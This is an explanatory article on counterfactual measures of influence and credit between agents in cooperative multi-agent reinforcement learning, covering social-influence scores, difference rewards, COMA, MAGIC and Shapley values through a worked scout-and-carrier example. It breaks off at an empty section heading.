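# Counterfactual measures of influence between AI agents and what they explain about teamwork

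## What does it mean for one agent to influence another?

A counterfactual measure of influence quantifies how much one AI agent affected the other agents or their joint result. An analyst calculates it by comparing what the agents did with what they would have done if one of them had acted differently. Most of these measures come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers developed some of them to train better teams and others to understand teams that were already trained. The same ideas now appear in work on teams of language models.

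### A team of two

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, such as a program steering a game character, a warehouse robot, or a language model calling software tools. Its policy is the rule, often partly random, by which it picks the next action from what it observes. The joint action is the combination of actions that all the agents take at one moment, and what happens next in the environment depends on all of them. In a fully cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward, a number for how well the team is doing. Each agent usually has only partial observation, meaning that it sees part of the environment and must guess the rest.

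Most of what follows uses an example team of two agents, a scout and a carrier. The scout goes left or right with equal probability. The carrier sees the scout's move, then goes left with probability 0.9 if the scout went left and 0.2 if the scout went right. The team scores one point when both end up on the same side and nothing otherwise, so it scores in 85 percent of runs (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.8).

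If the scout goes left, the carrier goes right and the team gets nothing, both agents receive the same reward of zero, which doesn't show whether the scout picked a bad side or the carrier failed to follow. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Agents that are still learning face it too. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that they cannot tell whether a change in the reward came from their own actions or from those of the others. They also struggle to distinguish a teammate's experiments from random events in the environment, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), and partial observation makes this worse.

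One consequence is free-riding, where an agent shares in the reward while contributing little or nothing to it. Reinforcement-learning papers call such an agent a "lazy agent". This can happen when one agent learns a good policy and a second holds back because its unskilled attempts would interfere. The team's reward may stay fairly high, which hides the second agent's idleness. In other tasks, the reward hides an agent's effort. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) deals with tasks that give no reward until a minimum number of agents coordinate, so an agent that does its part perfectly but is one teammate short gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing.

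### Seeing the scout move and making it move

Suppose that in a thousand logged runs, the carrier went left about 550 times, and the scout had also gone left in about 450 of those. If we see the carrier go left, the chance that the scout did too is then about 82 percent. This is an observation, a fact about which events tend to occur together, regardless of which causes which.

An intervention sets an agent's action, message or policy from outside while the rest of the system responds as it normally would. If the carrier is forced left, the scout still goes left only half the time, because it moved first and never looked at the carrier. The 82 percent was good evidence about what the scout did, but it doesn't predict the effect of moving the carrier. Forcing the scout does affect the carrier, which goes left with probability 0.9 when the scout is forced left and 0.2 when the scout is forced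 right.

Those last two figures also match the log, but only because nothing else connects the two moves. Suppose a lamp on the wall points left or right at random. The scout always obeys the lamp, and the carrier ignores the scout and responds to the lamp, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 as before. The log would look the same, but the carrier would now go left with probability 0.55 whichever way anyone pushed the scout. The scout would have no influence on the carrier, and the lamp would be a common cause that produces the whole pattern.

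People who study trained agents can mistake correlation for influence. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games with new random payoffs every round and let them exchange messages before moving. An agent's message predicted its own next move, as if it were announcing an intention. Yet in at least 89 percent of test games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The link between an agent's message and its own move was about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games, on a scale where zero means no relation). The message and the move were related because the same layers of the sender's neural network produced both. When the researchers used a separate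 network for each, the figure fell to 0.028.

### What would have happened in this run

A counterfactual question is about one recorded run. Suppose the scout and the carrier both went left in that run. We can then ask whether the carrier would still have gone left if the scout had gone right.

A counterfactual about yesterday's run has to keep what is already known about that run and change only the scout's move. The carrier went left, so whatever randomness there is in its policy came out in a way that sent it left. The answer may therefore differ from 0.2, which is the figure for runs in general. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three sorts of question on a ladder, with observation at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question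 on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. So a log alone is generally not enough to work out what an intervention would do, and even a perfect record of interventions may not be enough to work out what would have happened yesterday if the scout had moved differently.

What the top rung needs is a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the scout and the carrier, the noise is each agent's private roll of the dice. Let U₁ and U₂ be two independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then:

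- scout = left if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise right
- carrier = left if U₂ < 0.9, otherwise right (when the scout went left)
- carrier = left if U₂ < 0.2, otherwise right (when the scout went right)

These equations reproduce all the probabilities given so far. They are deterministic, so each pair of values for U₁ and U₂ produces exactly one run. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) build the same kind of model for long runs, with an equation for every action and every state of the environment.

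The calculation has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, *Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). Abduction means using the recorded run to narrow down the noise. Both agents went left, so U₂ was below 0.9. Action means replacing the scout's equation with "scout = right". Prediction means running the altered equations with U₂ still limited to values below 0.9. The carrier then goes left only if U₂ is below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

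That is barely different from 0.2. In the run that earned nothing, the scout went left and the carrier went right. U₂ was at least 0.9 in that run, so the carrier would have gone right after either move, and the chance that it would have gone left is zero. (Weighted by how often each run occurs when the scout goes left, the two answers average to 0.2.) The scout could therefore have earned the point in that run by going right, which no general probability shows. These answers depend on the equations, though. Other equations could match every probability above and give different counterfactuals, so the answers are not identifiable (fixed uniquely by the data and the stated assumptions) without a further assumption about the noise.

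Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the method to their simulation of a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. For one run in which the treatment failed, they estimated that it would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at the tenth step and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

Many papers use the word "counterfactual" more loosely than this. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a score computed by swapping one agent's action in a recorded situation while holding fixed what the teammate saw and remembered. The calculation can skip abduction because it compares the teammate's action probabilities, not the move the teammate went on to make, and the policy and all its inputs are recorded.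 On the definitions used here, it is closer to an intervention inside a recorded situation. In the scout example, it would use the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 in every run, including the one where the carrier would have gone right regardless.

### Influence on a teammate and influence on the result

So far the scout's influence has meant its effect on where the carrier goes. It can also mean the scout's effect on the team's reward, which can be quite different. Moving the scout from right to left raises the carrier's chance of going left by 0.7, but it raises the team's chance of a point by only 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, because the carrier follows fairly well in both directions.

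Under different rules, the scout can affect only the carrier's behaviour or only the reward. If both sides hold identical crates and the team is rewarded for any crate the carrier picks up, the scout still changes the carrier's behaviour by 0.7 but has no effect on the reward. If instead the carrier always goes left, towards a gate that opens only if the scout has gone left too, the scout has no effect on the carrier's behaviour. The reward still depends entirely on the scout, so measuring only its influence on behaviour would make it look useless.

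Some researchers measure influence on outcomes, and others measure influence on behaviour. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) are concerned with accountability, so they measure how much an action affected the outcome through other agents. They distinguish this from work on how one action influences another. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) focus on behaviour because they want a method for cases where no reward is available. In their toy example, one player steps on a key, a lock opens, and the other player becomes more certain of the way to the target. Had the key opened certain other locks, the second player would have had more places to go, but none of them useful. An action can therefore affect a teammate without helping it, and the researchers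 also check their scores against estimates of expected reward.

### Different from what?

Every score of this kind compares an agent's real behaviour with a baseline, meaning some alternative action or policy. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the data, and different baselines can give different scores that are all correct. Suppose the scout went left, which gives the carrier a 0.9 chance of going left. If the baseline is a scout that goes right, the carrier's chance is 0.2 and the difference is 0.7. If the baseline is the average over the moves the scout might have made, the carrier's chance is 0.55 and the difference is 0.35. The social-influence score of Jaques and colleagues starts from this average. If the baseline is a scout that always goes left, the difference is zero.

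In *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) accept that no single measure of influence suits every use. Their measure compares a teammate's expected long-run reward when an agent takes the best action for that teammate with the reward when it takes the worst. It therefore captures how much the agent could affect the teammate's reward in a given situation, regardless of what the agent actually did.

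The obvious baseline, in which the agent does nothing, is often the hardest to interpret. The carrier's policy covers a scout that went left or right, but not one that stayed put. Lowe and colleagues warn of the same problem in trained networks, where blanking out the messages may make performance collapse merely because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages never held any useful information. An analyst could easily mistake that collapse for evidence of influence.

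### Scores for training and scores for explaining

Many influence scores were originally training rewards. Jaques and colleagues add theirs to the reward that an agent earns from the environment, so that the agent learns to act in ways that change what others do. At about the same time, Lowe and colleagues proposed a variant of this score for measurement. Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble, have been used in both ways. Weinberg (2025) states in *MACIE* that methods for dividing credit during training do not explain the resulting behaviour, and that explaining a finished system is a separate task.

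An influence score has to meet different requirements as a training reward than as an explanation. A training reward succeeds if the team ends up better, so a rough or lopsided one may be good enough. Jaques and colleagues found, for example, that their results held up when they changed the formula for the distance between two sets of probabilities. That is reassuring for training, but an observer who wants to know which of two agents mattered more may get a different ranking from a different formula. In one version of their method, each agent estimates its own influence with a learned model of its teammates. Because that model is less accurate for teammates out of sight, the researchers give the influence reward only when the teammate is in view. This is sensible for training, but an explanation that followed the same rule would score an agent's influence on any teammate it could not see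 as zero.

Agents trained for millions of steps with a reward for influence will tend to have high influence scores, so a high score may show little more than that the training worked. The agents need not have gained that influence by being helpful. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, although cooperation did improve in their experiments.

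## How much did an agent's action change what its teammates did?

When the scout goes left, the social-influence score of Jaques and colleagues compares the carrier's 0.9 chance of following with its average chance of 0.55. Subtracting one from the other works when the carrier has only two possible moves. Agents in most experiments have more, so the score uses a formula that compares the probabilities of all possible moves.

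### Calculating the score

The calculation starts from a recorded moment, including everything the carrier saw and remembered, and has four steps:

1. Replace the scout's move with each move it could have made.
2. Run the carrier's policy again for each replacement, which gives chances of 0.9 and 0.2 of going left.
3. Average these results, weighting each by the scout's probability of making that move. With an even chance of each, the average is 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right.
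4. Measure how far the carrier's probabilities after the scout's real move are from this average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same possible moves x, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all the moves. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Here P is the carrier's real set of probabilities and Q is the average:

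- scout went left: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.293 nats
- scout went right: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.258 nats

Going left scores slightly higher because the carrier follows the scout more reliably in that direction. If the scout had several teammates, its score would be the sum of its influence on each one.

The scout goes each way half the time, so its average score is 0.275 nats. This is also the mutual information between the two agents' moves, the average amount by which knowing one move reduces uncertainty about the other. Its formula is Σ p(a,b) ln [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))], summed over all pairs of moves a and b. Mutual information is zero when the moves are independent. If the carrier always copied the scout, it would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two equally likely moves. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average score equals the mutual information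 in the given situation. They still reward agents using the score for the single move, because an agent can then learn more easily which of its moves had an effect. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't be used on its own to tell which of two agents influenced the other.

It can't rule out a common cause either. In the example where both agents respond to a lamp, the mutual information calculated from the log is still 0.275. The score drops to zero only once the analyst includes the lamp in what the carrier saw, so the calculation has to hold the carrier's view and memory fixed.

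They also tried a pointwise version of the score, which uses the move the teammate actually made. If the scout goes left and the carrier follows, this version gives ln(0.9/0.55), or 0.49. If the carrier goes right instead, it gives ln(0.1/0.45), or −1.50. The two versions have the same average, but for a single run in which the carrier didn't follow, the original score is 0.293 and the pointwise score is −1.50.

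### A scout that always goes left

Now suppose the scout always goes left. The average over the moves it might have made then contains only that move, so the calculation compares 0.9 with 0.9 and the score is zero, just as it would be if the carrier ignored the scout. But the carrier still responds to the scout, and its chance of going left would fall to 0.2 if the scout went another way.

The problem appears well before the scout becomes fully predictable. If it goes left 99 percent of the time, the carrier's average is 0.893. Going left then scores 0.0003 nats and the rare move to the right scores 1.31. The overall average is 0.013, about a twentieth of what it was, although nothing about the carrier has changed. In general, the score for a move can never exceed −ln p, where p is the agent's probability of making that move, because the average always includes the real move with weight p.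 A move with a probability of 0.99 can therefore score at most 0.01 nats. This limit may do little harm when the score is used as a training reward, since an agent can only get the reward by varying its moves, but it makes the score misleading as an explanation because policies usually become less random as training goes on.

One repair is to draw the alternative moves from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's habits, for example by giving every move equal weight. The scout that always goes left then scores 0.293 again. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a single robot arm, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) prove that if an outcome depends on the agent's action under one way of choosing actions, it does so under every way that gives each action some chance. Testing with equal weights is therefore enough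 to show whether the agent has any influence.

The proof covers only whether influence exists, and the amount still depends on the weights. The scout that goes left 99 percent of the time has some chance of making either move, and its average of 0.013 is above zero but far below 0.275. Equal weights are a convention that makes agents comparable, but they bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the carrier may never have seen some of these moves in training.

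A variant for very large groups has a similar limitation. In mean-field reinforcement learning, each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours, which keeps the calculation manageable with hundreds of agents. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure each neighbour's influence by replacing that average with the neighbour's action and taking the KL divergence between the agent's policy before and after. They then give neighbours with a larger effect more weight in the average. This method picks out neighbours that act unusually. But if all the neighbours take the same action, replacing the average with any one neighbour's action changes nothing, so each scores zero even if together they determine what the agent does.

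### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested their reward in two games with five agents. In both, each agent earns a point for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too many soon runs out. In both games, an agent does better in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

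In the first experiment, the researchers had some agents, the influencers, move first, and the rest saw those moves before choosing their own. The score, in its basic form, measured only the influencers' effect on the others. Without a fixed order, two agents' moves would each depend on the other at the same instant, and the researchers could not consistently change one and recalculate the other. Groups with influencers eventually collected more than groups of standard agents, and more than groups that could see each other's moves but got no reward for influence.

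The researchers then looked at how an influencer in one high-scoring Cleanup run had gained its influence, and found that it used its movements to signal whether there were apples to collect. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples to grow. When it set off, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and that agent's action probabilities changed. If the influencer stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared. This is a case study of one successful run, but the researchers saw a similar effect in Harvest.

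They also checked the score in a small game where they knew which action was influential. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could let it out or eat apples. Standard agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of runs, and the score jumped when they did.

In the second experiment, agents could send each other symbols, which the others received one step later. The researchers gave the influence reward only to the part of the network that chose the symbols. An agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10 percent of timesteps, and the listeners' moves were clearly related to the symbols only then. Averaging an agent's influence over a whole run can therefore hide the few timesteps when it was high.

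Jaques and colleagues argue that this kind of influence has to be useful to the listener, because a listener learns only from the apples it collects and can ignore any message that doesn't help it. They also report that agents that were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. The argument is plausible, but the correlations are weak support for it, because successful training could produce both responsive listeners and high rewards. Scrambling the messages in trained groups and counting the apples collected would have tested it more directly. The researchers add that the argument relies on agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence only over time.

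In the third experiment, each agent estimated its own influence with a learned model of the others. The model was a neural network that predicted the others' next moves from their previous moves and the agent's own view of the game, so no agent needed access to another's policy. Because the effect now appeared one step later, every agent could influence every other, and the fixed order was no longer needed. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, a later study of the same two games, rewarded all the agents this way.

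The final rewards, added up over the whole group, were:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Previous best (a penalty for unequal rewards) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard agents in both games, but each beat the previous best method in only one game. The Harvest figures exclude any run in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high totals because, with one agent idle, the others could more easily avoid exhausting the supply. When the researchers weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples, the influence methods still scored higher.

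Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that influence can be uncooperative, and later researchers have emphasized this problem more. Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025), in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, point out that an agent could earn the influence reward by hindering its teammates. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes it as a reward for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits. Gonzalez and colleagues add that agents' moves remain close to random in tasks where almost every combination of actions earns nothing, so the score can reflect that randomness rather than influence.

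### From a teammate's next move to its next state

An agent can affect more than a teammate's next move. Gonzalez and colleagues trained a drone and a rover to reach a target that only the drone could detect, with a team reward that depended entirely on how close the rover got. The drone led the rover to the target in all 50 runs. When the researchers repeated the runs with the drone frozen at its starting point, the rover shuttled between four nearby positions. The drone clearly influenced the rover, but that influence built up over many steps, and a score based on the rover's next move would have captured only a little of it at a time.

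Seitzer and colleagues measure influence on states, such as an object's position, instead of on actions. For a given situation, they calculate the conditional mutual information between the agent's action and the object's state one step later. To estimate this, they train a neural network to predict where the object will be after each action, sample 64 actions with equal probability, and average the KL divergence between each prediction and the mixture of all 64 predictions. The formula has the same form as the average social-influence score, with the object's next state in place of the teammate's next move.

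Seitzer and colleagues score the situation rather than the action. Suppose a robot arm is next to an object and moves away from it. The object stays where it is, but it would have moved if the arm had pushed it, so by this test the arm's retreat is a cause of the object's position. Every other action available at that moment is a cause in the same sense. They therefore say only that the arm has influence in that situation, and don't try to identify which of its actions used it. Applied to the carrier's moves, the same approach would give the scout a score of 0.275 whether it went left or right. The score shows when an agent could have made a difference, which may be quite different from when it did.

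The researchers tested how well this measure detected when a simulated arm could affect an object, using the arm's possible range of movement as the reference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97, while a contact sensor scored 0.79. An earlier method, which infers influence from a neural network's attention weights (the numbers that set how strongly it uses each input), scored 0.46, no better than guessing. This result is a reason for caution about using attention weights to measure influence.

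Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure an agent's influence on a teammate rather than on an object. In their example, a robot moving towards another one nearby strongly influences it, whatever the first robot does next, whereas a distant robot has little influence. They calculate how much each agent's action could affect each teammate's next state, again giving the alternatives equal weight, and add the total to the agent's reward. This encourages agents to move into positions where they can affect one another.

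Teams trained this way generally beat teams with the social-influence reward in simulated tasks such as chasing prey and spreading out to cover landmarks. To test the equal weights, Du and colleagues instead used actions from the agents' stored experience, and a team of five predators did markedly worse. They conclude that intervening gives more accurate estimates of influence, because the stored actions came from a mixture of old policies. They may well be right, but the experiment measured only the team's performance. Unlike the robot-arm study, it didn't compare the estimates with the agents' true effects.

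### Looking several steps ahead

An agent that steps aside to let a teammate through may have no effect on the teammate's next state but a large effect on where the teammate is three steps later. A measure that covers only the next step would miss this later effect. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by simulating what would have followed from each alternative action.

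Their method starts from the real situation and the real actions of all the agents. It then makes 64 copies in which one agent takes a different action, chosen with equal probability from those available, while the others act as they did. A learned model of the environment predicts the next state for the real version and for every copy. From then on, all the agents follow their own policies in each version, so a teammate can react to the changed situation and the effects can spread. After three steps the simulation stops. The agent's effect is

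effect = average of ‖z(real) − z(copy)‖

where z describes a teammate's condition, such as its position, speed or health, and the average runs over copies, teammates and the three steps. Because the alternatives don't depend on the agent's habits, a scout that always goes left can still get a high score. And because the formula compares the real action with the others, the score again describes what the agent did and not only where it was.

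Two simulated futures can also differ by chance. Suppose the carrier ignores the scout and picks a side at random. If the simulation draws a new random number for each copy, the carrier will pick different sides in half of the comparisons, and the scout will appear to have influenced it. Yu and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical analysis by assuming that all the versions share the same random events. Their training procedure, however, samples actions whenever a policy is random, so anyone using the score as an explanation would have to make the copies share random numbers there too.

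The method did better than its predecessors as a training reward. In a predator–prey task, teams trained with it earned an average reward of 57.6, compared with 45.4 for the method of Du and colleagues, 42.9 for the social-influence reward and 34.1 with no influence reward. Over three tasks of this kind, it improved on Du and colleagues' method by an average of 26.9 percent. On six battle maps from the video game StarCraft, it won an average of 86.0 percent of games, compared with 78.1 percent for their method.

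Most of this improvement came from looking further ahead. When the simulation was cut to one step, the predator–prey reward fell from 57.6 to 41.8, lower than the older one-step methods achieved. On three of the StarCraft maps, the win rate rose from 82.5 percent with one step to 88.8 percent with three, but fell to 68.2 percent with ten, below the 75.6 percent for teams without any influence reward.

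The reason is that small errors in the learned model accumulate. Yu and colleagues also measured how well the predicted differences identified the actions that really had large effects, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Three-step simulations scored 0.90 and ten-step simulations scored 0.49. This check is more informative to an observer than the win rates, because it shows that ten-step predictions can't be used to tell which actions mattered. But when the researchers delayed the rewards on one map by four steps, eight-step simulations worked best.

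### Why MAGIC needs a gate

A large effect on a teammate can be harmful. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a predator cuts across a teammate's path and forces it onto a route away from the prey. The predator gets a high score because the teammate's future changes a great deal, even though the change spoils the hunt. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the measure then only captures more of the disruption.

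MAGIC therefore multiplies each agent's effect by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well things went for the team. The calculation uses the advantage, which is how much better a step turned out than expected:

advantage = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the team's reward for the step, V is a learned estimate of the rewards still to come from a state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Both r and V leave out the bonus for influence, so agents can't raise the gate's value merely by influencing each other. The gate is 0.5 for a step with an average advantage and about 0.27 for a step one standard deviation below average. Harmful influence still earns a bonus, but a smaller one than helpful influence of the same size.

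Without the gate, the predator–prey reward fell from 57.6 to 47.3, and the average win rate on the three StarCraft maps fell from 88.8 to 84.4 percent. The gate mattered most when the effect estimates were poor. Yu and colleagues added heavy random noise to the agents' movements, which made the estimates little better than guesses. Teams then scored 14.2 with the ungated reward, 21.4 with no influence reward, and 22.8 with the gated reward. The gate prevented most of the loss, but rewarding influence gained almost nothing under that much noise.

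All the agents share the same gate at each step because it depends on the team's result, not on each agent's contribution. If one predator blocks a teammate while the others catch the prey, the gate opens for the blocker as well. Yu and colleagues tried giving each agent its own gate, based on how much the expected reward would have changed had that agent acted differently. Teams trained with these individual gates earned a predator–prey reward of 55.9, no better than with the shared gate. But to tell whether the blocker helped or hindered, an observer needs the same kind of comparison, between the team's reward and what it would have been had the blocker acted differently.

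## How much did an agent change the team's result?

The simplest comparison is the replacement effect, the team's result minus the result it would have had with one agent removed or swapped for a baseline policy. If the predators earn 10 points and would have earned 12 without the blocker, the blocker's replacement effect is −2.

The idea entered multi-agent learning as a training reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, studied a puzzle in which 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night is worth most when six agents attend and almost nothing when it is crowded. When every agent received the total value of all seven nights as its reward, the group needed 6,500 weeks to settle, because the effect of any one choice was lost among 167 others. The researchers then rewarded each agent with

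difference reward = G(everyone's choices) − G(the same choices, with this agent at home)

where G is the total value of the week. The group now settled more than 30 times faster. They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as if he had never existed. Later papers call it the difference reward. An agent can't change the second term, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

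Difference rewards still work well when a simulator can replay a moment exactly. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), each agent's reward came from replaying one step without the water or other suppression the agent had applied. The final burn score, where lower is better, was 20.9 percent, compared with 26.6 percent when all agents shared one reward.

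These differences can be puzzling as explanations. In the bar problem's best arrangement, six nights have six visitors each and the other 132 agents all attend the seventh. If one of six visitors stays at home, the value of that night falls only from 2.21 to 2.17. Each of the 36 agents on the six smaller nights therefore has a replacement effect close to zero, although together they earn about 13 points a week.

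Wolpert and colleagues also held everyone else's choices fixed. They saw this as a strength because nobody has to work out how the group would have reacted, but an observer often wants to know that. In the run where the scout and the carrier both went left and earned a point, changing the scout's move to right and keeping the carrier's the same would earn the team nothing, so the effect of the scout's move is 1. If the carrier can respond, it will probably go right as well, which gives the team about a 0.8 chance of the point and reduces the effect to about 0.2.

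### Comparing a move with the agent's other moves

Calculating a difference reward usually takes a simulator, and somebody has to choose the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both requirements with a method known as COMA. They trained a critic, a neural network that estimates Q(s, u), the total reward the team can expect if the agents take the joint action u in state s and then follow their policies. Each agent learns from its counterfactual advantage:

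A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′)

The sum runs over all the actions u′ open to the agent, and π(u′) is the probability that it would choose each one. The baseline is therefore the agent's average behaviour, with its teammates' actions at that step held fixed. Tumer and Wolpert had already used an average-action baseline, which they called the "aristocrat utility", in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. In their task, 100 agents each decided whether to include a faulty measuring device in a group whose errors should cancel out. Agents with the average-action baseline found better groups than agents whose baseline was a fixed default action.

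COMA holds teammates fixed for only one step, so an agent's score can depend on how the designer divides time into steps. In the scout example, suppose both agents move in the same step. With the carrier fixed on the left, the scout's two moves are worth 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so going left has an advantage of 0.5. If the carrier instead moves one step later, the critic's estimates account for the carrier's response. The scout's moves are then worth 0.9 and 0.8, and the advantage of going left falls to 0.05, a tenth of its earlier value.

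Foerster and colleagues found that COMA improved on similar training methods in small StarCraft battles. It became very influential, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better. A more basic limitation is that COMA can't show which agent in a finished team contributed more, because each agent's advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often it makes each move (here +0.05 for left and −0.05 for right). The advantages can show that a move was better than the agent's usual ones, but a scout that always goes left gets zero every time, as it does with the social-influence score.

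The critic may also misjudge combinations of actions. *COSAC* (2026) includes a game in which the reward depends on how two agents' actions combine. A model that added up a separate term for each agent explained 18 percent of the variation in reward on new examples. Including terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64 percent and cut the error in the second agent's estimated credit by more than half.

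### Three carriers and an idler

Suppose a team has three carriers and an idler that does nothing. The team earns one point if it moves a heavy crate, which takes two carriers. If any one carrier is removed, the other two still move the crate, and removing the idler also changes nothing. All four replacement effects are zero, so they don't show that the carriers did the work.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, handles this by also considering smaller teams. Imagine the agents joining one at a time in every possible order, and credit each with the amount by which the result improves when it joins. The average of these credits is its Shapley value. In this job, the second carrier to arrive always earns the point:

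| Order in which the carriers join | Carrier that earns the point |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The idler can join at any of four positions in each order, which makes 24 orders in all. Each carrier earns the point in 8 of them, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The idler's value is zero because its arrival never changes the result.

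The general formula groups together the orders in which the same agents have arrived before agent i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is the result that a group S achieves, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every group without agent i. Adding carrier A changes the result only for groups with exactly one other carrier, which are {B}, {C}, {B, idler} and {C, idler}. Each has a weight of 1/12, so the four weights again add up to 1/3.

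Shapley values add up to the full team's result minus the result with nobody present, which makes them a natural way to divide credit. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same averaging to divide an effect that passes through several agents. But someone deciding whether the team can spare an agent needs the replacement effect. If the crate needed all three carriers, each carrier's replacement effect would rise from 0 to 1, while its Shapley value would still be 1/3. Neither number measures how hard an agent worked.

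### Running a team with members missing

An exact calculation needs the result for every possible group of agents. There are 2ⁿ groups for n agents, so four agents form 16 and twenty form more than a million. Each group also has to play many times, because most environments and policies are partly random. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) reports that with 20 agents the calculation took about two hours for a single step of a simple foraging game.

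The usual shortcut is to sample groups at random. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) ran each sampled group with and without the agent and averaged the differences. When three equally fast predators chased one prey, estimates from 1,000 samples were within 5 percent of the exact values on average. The same number of samples took about ten hours for five agents in Harvest, the apple-picking game.

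They also used the values to find an agent that the team didn't need. Of six agents trained in Harvest, five had similar values and one had a value close to zero. In replays, that agent wandered around without picking apples. When the researchers removed it from the game, the group's total reward stayed at about 450. Removing the agent is a stronger check on the values than most studies offer.

Most simulators don't allow an agent to be removed, so researchers usually leave it in place and change what it does. Heuillet and colleagues tried having the agent do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, the scores with a do-nothing substitute differed from those with a random one by an average of 73.1 points, about a sixth of the team's reward. They preferred the do-nothing substitute because randomly moving agents stripped trees bare and bumped into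 the edges of the map. But as Mahjoub and colleagues point out, an agent that stands still can get in its teammates' way.

The problem of unfamiliar inputs also arises here, because the remaining agents learned their policies in a full team. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about deleting one language model's output from another's input.

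Mahjoub and colleagues measure each agent's importance without testing small groups. At each step, they copy the environment once for each agent, have that agent do nothing in its copy, and subtract the copy's reward from the real one. The agent's importance is the average difference over all steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. In foraging and warehouse games, the results correlated strongly with Shapley values. When they gave three foragers different strengths, the method ranked them correctly.

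That agreement wouldn't hold for the three carriers, whose replacement effects are all zero. The method also compares rewards only within a single step, so an agent that opens a door gets no credit when a teammate collects something behind it ten steps later.

### One scout, four scores

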